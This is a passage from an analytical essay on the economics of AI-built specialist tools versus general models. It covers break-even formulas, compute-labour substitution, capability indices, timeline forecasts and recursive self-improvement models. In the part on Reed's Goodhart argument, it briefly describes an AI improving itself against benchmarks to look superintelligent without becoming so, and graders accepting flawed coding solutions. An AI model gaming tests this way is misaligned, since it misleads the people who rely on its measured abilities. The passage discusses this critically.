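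Falling prices also make any scheduler a worse investment, even one that AI builds. The firm pays for it at today's prices, but it receives the savings later, when the general model costs less. If g falls by a factor of k each year, the savings over T years are equal to

E = (1 − k^(−T)) / ln k

years of savings at today's price. The table applies this to the $20,000 scheduler with a life of two years, ignoring upkeep and the small cost of running it.

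| Fall in g | Value of two years' savings, in years at today's price | Routes needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 200,000 |
| 40% a year, Zhu's estimate per token | 1.25 | 319,000 |
| Fivefold a year, the low estimate of Gundlach and colleagues | 0.60 | 671,000 |
| Tenfold a year, their high estimate | 0.43 | 930,000 |
| Thirteenfold a year, Emberson and Roodman's estimate | 0.39 | 1,032,000 |

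The earlier result that the AI-built threshold doesn't move comes from comparing a scheduler built today with one built after prices have fallen. A firm that expects prices to fall quickly has good reason to wait, or to build something cheap that it can soon replace.

The price of building, B, may also rise while the price of direct use, g, falls. This could happen if only the newest models can build a good scheduler, while an older model can plan routes adequately. AI-built systems would then become less competitive with direct use, just as human-built ones do.

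### A cheaper system may do the job worse

The break-even formula assumes that both systems do equally good work. Trooskens and colleagues also tested their systems on 5,680 invoices. The text was often hard to read, and layouts varied between companies. Fixed text-matching rules got 20.3% of the key fields right, while the general model got 80.0%.

To allow for mistakes, let c be the cost of one mistake, and let e_s and e_g be the error rates of the specialist system and the general model. The break-even volume becomes

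N = B / ((g − s) − c · (e_s − e_g))

Suppose each task is to read one field, at the prices in the scheduler example. The rules save about five cents per field but make 60 more mistakes per 100 fields than the general model. If a mistake costs more than about eight cents, the rules are more expensive overall, no matter how many fields they read.

Trooskens and colleagues did better by letting code control the sequence of steps and calling a model only to read the fields. Their system matched the general model on key fields, scored 80.4% against its 74.5% on individual invoice items, and took less than half as long. But it isn't a specialist system in the strict sense, since it still needs a general model at run time. Several of the researchers work for XY.AI Labs, and their cost comparison leaves out the human labour of writing the templates and specifications.

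For the parcel firm, route quality could easily matter more than the price of tokens. If a van's daily route costs $200 and the scheduler's routes are 1% cheaper to drive than the general model's, the firm saves about $2.05 a route instead of five cents, and the break-even volume drops from 401,000 routes to about 9,800. If the general model's routes are 1% cheaper to drive, the scheduler isn't worth building at any volume.

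### Custom training for every small task

Patel makes the related argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that custom training isn't worth the cost for small tasks specific to one lab. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was looking at dots on slides and deciding which were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem that a model could easily be trained to solve. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because the training would have to be set up for the way one lab prepares its slides, then again for the lab's next small task. He argues that human workers are valuable because they can learn such tasks without custom training.

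Each of these tasks has a small N, and the firm has to pay B again for each one. Computation may be the cheapest part of B. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates that a small model could replace 80.4% of the labour in a task with two categories, and a medium-sized model 91.1%. Sorting dots into macrophages and everything else is a two-category task. With 500 categories, a 1% increase in training steps raised the share of labour replaced by 0.54% at small scale, but only by 0.11% at medium scale.

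Cheap AI labour weakens Patel's example. Suppose the biologist earns $60 an hour and spends five seconds on each of 20,000 dots a year. The work costs about $1,670 a year, less than a typical engineer would charge for a week. But if an AI agent could train a good enough classifier for $100, and the biologist spent five hours labelling examples and checking the results, the total cost would be $400, which the lab would recover in about three months.

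That doesn't help with a task that comes up ten times and then changes. Patel says people do a hundred things a day that require judgement and knowledge of their workplace, and that these tasks vary from day to day. However cheap AI labour becomes, it isn't worth collecting 2,000 examples of a task that will come up ten times. An AI that learned on the job would be much more useful for such tasks.

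Patel accepts that developers should train models once to use common tools such as web browsers, because many people will use the skill. The parcel firm's scheduler serves only one company, but it does the same job every morning, so most of his objection doesn't apply to it.

### Is AI labour better spent on general models?

Even if a specialist system pays for itself, the same AI labour might do more good by improving general models. Suppose a company's general model does 10 billion tasks a year at five cents each. Cutting that cost by 1% would save $5 million a year, while the scheduler saves the parcel firm about $30,000. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a real gain of this size, in which AlphaEvolve discovered algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

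But the parcel firm can't improve Gemini or Claude, and it doesn't need to know the best use of all AI labour. If AI companies can make more money by using their chips for research, they will charge customers more for AI labour, which raises the firm's B. The two uses also overlap, because improving a general model can mean writing very specialised code for it, as in the AlphaEvolve example. This fits the version of the reversal reading in which special cases accumulate around a learned model.

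The objection is strongest if AI companies can keep turning extra labour into better models. That depends on how well labour can replace computation in AI research. More careful thought can make some experiments unnecessary, but researchers eventually have to test their ideas, which takes computation.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour and computation are substitutes, and a large supply of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the output. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula in which K is the computation available for research, L is labour, γ is the weight on computation, and research effort is

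F = (γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The table starts with one unit of each input, gives them equal weight and increases only the labour.

| Labour | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 30.3 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.00 |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers can only double the research effort until there is more computation for experiments.

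Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as part of a study of whether AI research could speed itself up. They looked at how the companies' use of computation per employee changed as computation became cheaper relative to wages, and got an estimate of 2.58, which makes computation and labor strong substitutes. When they instead measured computation by the number of experiments it could support at nearly the size of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make the inputs perfect complements.

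The estimates differ because a unit of computation became cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment close to the frontier became more expensive. The first estimate is probably the better guide if small experiments reliably predict what happens in large models, and the second probably is if researchers have to test their ideas at close to full size.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the objection. The data cover 27 company-years, and many of the figures are estimates. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research computation was one third of its training computation in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of possible frontier experiments constant, which could badly distort the second estimate.

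Work that only people can do may be another limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as many tasks that complement one another, some of which AI can't yet do. In this model, better technology increases the AI research produced by each unit of computation and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The complementarity is an assumption, but it fits what Kirgis and colleagues found. Their agents had plenty of engineering capacity but lacked the judgement to recognise a poor research design and start again.

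If labour and computation are strong complements, an AI company would soon gain little from running more AI researchers, and the objection is much weaker. But experiments would then be very valuable, and the chips that run AI labour for a parcel firm could run them instead. The firm's scheduler would still have to be worth the price of the chips used to build it.

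## What each reading predicts, and which one forecasts should use

What people should measure to forecast AI progress depends on which of the four views is right. If cheap AI labour has brought back knowledge engineering, progress in a field should depend on how much labour goes into it. If progress still comes from general learners, the trend in general models should predict most of the progress in individual fields.

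The views disagree about five quantities:

1. the date when some AI system can first do a task, at any price
2. whether gains arrive in many fields together or in one field at a time
3. how much computation people use to run AI systems once they exist
4. how soon a capability reaches people without a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of the day
5. how much tools built by AI speed up AI research

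The predictions in the table follow from the arguments for each view, though its supporters haven't all made them.

| Quantity | Reversal | Vindication | Direct use | Lasting specialisation | Data that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First capability | When someone spends enough AI labour on the field | When general models, or the tools they build, become good enough | When a general model can do the task itself | Earliest in a system focused on the task | Trends in general capability, and how long past specialists led |
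| Gains across fields | One at a time, in the order people choose | Together, but sooner where results are easy to test | Together | One at a time | Whether benchmark scores rise together, and how much work each new skill takes |
| Computation at run time | Low | High while models build tools, low afterwards | High, and rising with use | Low to moderate | Revenue from general models |
| Spread | Fast, because rules are easy to copy | Fast for finished tools, slower for the ability to build them | As fast as other general models catch up | Different in each field | The gap between frontier models and the rest |
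| AI research | Many separate gains from special cases | Gains that build on one another | Depends on the model, with little added by stored tools | Large in some research tasks, small in others | Estimates of how much AI speeds up research |

### One number for general capability

Forecasters usually start from a single measure. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines models' scores on many benchmarks. In essence, Epoch gives each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a steepness α_b, and chooses the values that best fit

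score of m on b ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

A higher C_m raises the predicted score on every benchmark, so the formula fits well only if better models tend to be better at everything. But the index is for general models, so a program like the scheduler, which can attempt only one kind of task, has no meaningful place on it.

General capability follows computation fairly closely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate from Epoch's data that the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training computation grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They also cite estimates that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If both count equally, the index should rise each year by between

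6.5 · (ln 4 + ln 3) ≈ 16 points and 6.5 · (ln 5 + ln 3) ≈ 18 points

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, puts the current rate at 15 points a year, which roughly matches the calculated rise. More than half of that calculated rise comes from extra computation, as we would expect from the economic half of the bitter lesson.

The group's own forecasts come from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which works roughly as follows.

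1. Training computation and better algorithms combine into "effective compute". ECI rises in a straight line with its logarithm.
2. At some level of effective compute, the "automated coder" arrives. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
3. Automated coding and research improve the algorithms faster, which raises effective compute further.
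4. The process continues to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give three ways to set the level in step 2. They can extrapolate the length of the coding tasks that models complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, or the "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes the company's software engineers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the time left is

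t = d · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and d is the time in which u − 1 doubles. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. They give about 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. But each method converts its evidence into a level on the same general measure, so their agreement doesn't show whether one measure is enough.

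The revenue method shows the assumption most clearly, because it treats a company's revenue as a function of how capable its models are. The AI Futures Project finds that revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or about a year's progress. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualized revenue only tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, while Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Both companies sell models near the frontier, so capability can't explain the whole difference. The forecasters acknowledge that the method leaves out other causes of revenue, such as how much computation a company sets aside for customers. Their median estimates of current growth are five- to sevenfold a year.

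They make a similar simplification by assuming that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland thinks that modelling data separately would probably lengthen the forecast timelines a bit, at least where models can't rely on synthetic data.

#### A year of revised forecasts

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of the coding tasks models could complete seemed to be doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. In August the group judged that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario.

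By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had calculated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They used figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

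Others read the evidence more cautiously. The commentator thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on real work inside OpenAI and Google that AI completes much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. Between June and October, the length of internal research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than in the forecasts. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so he and METR could both be right.

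Most of the evidence behind the new dates concerns coding and AI research. Forecasters extend it to the other cognitive tasks in step 4 mainly by assuming that one general capability drives them all.

### Feedback loops in AI research

Two papers from September 2026 examine step 3 in more detail. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Better AI systems act as a larger research workforce, which builds still better systems. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jeff Clune, whose AI-generating algorithms anticipated part of the idea.

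They write the growth of software quality A as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, they assume that E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

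Past data on three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. The estimates are very uncertain, since the 90% intervals for two of the three areas include values of r below 1. Chan and colleagues' calculation also omits possible shortages of computation and data.

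General capability enters through A, which stands for every kind of improvement in software. If a model's running cost halves, a company can run twice as many copies, so E doubles. If the model instead becomes more capable, nobody knows how many extra researchers that is worth, and Chan and colleagues call their assumption about this "potentially questionable". The assumption could also understate the gain, since perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius.

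Outside the equation, they allow for much more variation between fields. AI research offers fast, clear feedback, while biology may depend on slow and expensive experiments. AI could become superhuman in narrow areas such as mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general.

#### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computation. In their main calculation, this requires

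ρ · ε_RC · ε_CA > 1

The first term, ρ, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have tripled each year, so ρ is 1. The term ε_CA is the slope of 6.5 ECI points mentioned above. The last term, ε_RC, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing two versions of Claude that are 16 points apart. When the older one came out in early 2025, AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. That is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The staff probably overestimate their gain, so the loop currently seems too weak to sustain an acceleration, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

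The answer is sensitive to ρ. If ρ were as high as the estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use, the threshold would fall to between 8% and 13%, and a 9% gain would be enough at the bottom of that range. This is only a rough check, because the two papers count research inputs differently. In a METR (2026) note on an earlier version, two of the authors called their calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

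#### Letting capabilities separate

Cunningham and colleagues also build versions of the model that don't treat capability as a single general ability. These versions are the most useful for judging what AI-built tools do. One separates the ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy, and its feedback loop depends only on the first. AI could then get better at AI research faster and faster, while its ability to run a delivery company improved slowly for lack of data.

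Another version divides AI research itself. Suppose 60% of the cost of training goes on calculations that AI is good at optimising, and 40% on something it can't improve. Making those calculations ten times cheaper reduces the total cost to 46% of what it was, so training becomes about 2.2 times as efficient. However much AI improves the calculations, the overall gain can't exceed 2.5 times. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI starts to improve the other 40% as well.

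They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run more efficiently, and less in designing new architectures. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in a model's training time is an example of such efficiency work. These tools may also run into natural limits. If chip code already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed, no amount of AI labour can more than double its speed.

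### Does every field need its own practice?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) is willing to suppose that AI will fully automate AI research, but he doesn't think superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow.

1. AI systems become good at the things they practise.
2. For most tasks, AI companies lack the data that practice requires. What they have is text that describes the task or gives advice about it.
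3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulation can't fill the gap. An AI in a data centre can't tell whether it is improving at a task it doesn't yet understand, and some of the facts don't exist until customers, voters or rivals react.

Conclusion: outside coding, capability will depend on companies putting AI to work in each field and collecting data there.

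Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI that improved itself against benchmarks would look more and more like a superintelligence without becoming one. Reed points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test.

Coding is the main exception to his argument, because the text programmers produce is the work itself. For most other jobs, he thinks training a model on text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI models. Mechanize says one engineer spends a week on an environment that corrects a single failure seen in a frontier model.

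Like Anna Rogers, Beren Millidge sees this kind of training as a return to knowledge engineering. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes him comparing the practice of paying experts for worked examples of their reasoning to the era of expert systems. Patel extends his argument about such training to automated AI researchers, which wouldn't need to know how to make PowerPoint slides. If AI companies still pay to teach models such skills, they apparently don't expect an automated researcher to make the training unnecessary soon. That inference is rather weak, since the companies may simply be teaching these skills to attract customers in the meantime.

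On Reed's account, gains should come one field at a time, as the reversal reading and lasting specialisation predict. But he thinks AI has to learn from experience, which is close to Sutton's position and isn't a defence of knowledge engineering. He also thinks most of that experience is outside the data centre.

#### The reply that AI can build the practice environment

A general model might be able to create the practice it needs. If one engineer can build an environment in a week, a thousand environments would take that engineer about 20 years, but AI agents could divide the work and finish it quickly. Cunningham and colleagues note that people are only beginning to learn how to build better environments, and that AI could help design future ones. In mathematics and coding, models already learn from their own attempts.

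The parcel firm shows the limits of this reply. A model could build a simulator from maps, traffic records and last year's orders, and practise planning millions of mornings in it. The simulator could estimate how long a route takes, but not how many customers would cancel if their parcels started arriving at dinner time, unless the firm had already tried that and recorded the results. A model might guess, but practising against its own guess would only make it better at planning for customers who behave as it guessed.

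The reply applies to fields with known rules or good records, and Reed's argument applies to those where the answer depends on how people react. He probably overstates how much data is missing, because firms hold years of orders, complaints and case files that AI companies don't have access to, though he does expect the owners of such data to gain bargaining power.

He also argues that AI researchers couldn't develop a general way to learn on the job without varied, real problems to test it on. This argument is less convincing because a company could compare learning methods on existing games, old records and its own daily work.

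Even if Reed is right that capability has to wait for deployment, the wait may not be long. Companies seem to be adopting general models very quickly, judging by the revenue figures that You and Bye report. Millidge has suggested to Patel that specialised agents might do jobs and then pass what they learn back to a central model. Gains would still begin in separate fields, but they would be added to the general model. Patel expects diminishing returns from this, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn more than the next thousand.

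### How each view can mislead a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how AI will change van-route planning over the next three years.

A forecaster who uses the reversal reading counts the routing rules that AI labour has written so far. None of them covers a message such as "leave it with whoever is in at number nine", so the forecaster predicts that AI won't handle such messages until somebody writes rules for them. A general model can already read these messages, so the predicted date is too late, even though the reversal reading describes the scheduler's code well enough.

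Even if only a frontier model can write a good scheduler, a firm that has such a model can build the scheduler and sell copies that run on any cheap server. Someone who applies the vindication reading to spread could overlook this and make the opposite kind of mistake, concluding that firms without a frontier model will have to wait.

Assuming direct use of AI gives a poor forecast of computation. For the parcel firm in the break-even example, a forecaster who assumed direct use would predict $30,000 a year of run-time computation, but with a scheduler the firm spends $60 a year. Its total spending on AI falls by less, because building the scheduler adds $10,000 a year over its two-year life.

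Finally, a specialist's success this year is weak evidence about what the next general model can do, since a later general model overtook o1-ioi. If the scheduler beats every general model, a believer in lasting specialisation might infer that general models will stay poor at planning, but the scheduler may be ahead only because it is faster and cheaper.

### Choosing a reading for each quantity

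These mistakes suggest that forecasters should use the vindication reading to forecast frontier capabilities, and count specialist systems separately when forecasting cost, spread and deployment. Past cases support most of this proposal, but it needs some changes.

For the first date of a capability, a trend in general models isn't quite enough. Let t_G be the date when a general model can do a task and t_S the date when a specialist can. The capability first exists at

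t = min(t_G, t_S)

so a forecast of t_G gives only the latest possible date. Johan Land's puzzle-solving system was about two months ahead of general models, and DeepMind's olympiad specialists were up to a year ahead. A forecaster who watches only general models could be late by similar amounts in other fields where someone has worked hard on a specialist.

Whether gains arrive together depends on the field. General capability is a reasonable guide where tests are easy to run or good records exist. Elsewhere, a forecaster should allow extra time for deployment and data collection, as Reed suggests. That delay is hard to estimate because it depends on how much practice in one field improves a model in others. Patel points out that reinforcement learning on language models has no well-established public trend comparable to the one for training on text.

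Better evidence supports treating deployment separately. Patel thinks models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Naam's figures fit that description. In *AI #197* (thezvi), the same commentator finds GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in several ways, though this is one user's opinion. None of this evidence is about specialist systems, but it shows that even a general model's place on a capability index isn't enough to predict how much work it will do.

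Forecasts should also measure the spread of general models separately from the spread of the specialist systems they build. By ECI, the AI Futures Project puts Chinese models about seven months behind the leading American ones. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download are four months behind the best closed ones. These gaps indicate how long a firm without a frontier model must wait for a similar general model. The firm could have a finished scheduler the day somebody shares the file, but it would still need a capable model or a programmer to fix the scheduler when it broke.

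Keeping separate counts risks counting the same tool twice. When a model writes a program during a test and uses it to score higher, the model's measured capability already includes that program. A forecaster should count the program separately only if somebody keeps it for later use.

#### Where the data can't decide

Run-time computation is the hardest quantity to forecast from published data. The revenue of AI companies shows strong demand for general models, but it doesn't distinguish between customers using a model to plan today's routes and those using it to write a scheduler that will replace it. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research computation spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. Much of that computation could have gone into building tools, which would fit either the vindication or the reversal reading. According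 to thezvi, OpenAI has also suggested tracking its base models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This would give forecasters another general measure but wouldn't show how many specialist systems are in use.

AI research is the other difficult case. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of their research budgets AI companies spend on running models for research. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers the entire acceleration and doesn't separate tools that AI built from research that models did directly. Progress at twice the old rate could come mostly from better tools for a few easily measured parts of training, or from models that are better at research in general. In the first case, the speed-up should fade as those parts approach their limits, while in the second it could keep growing.
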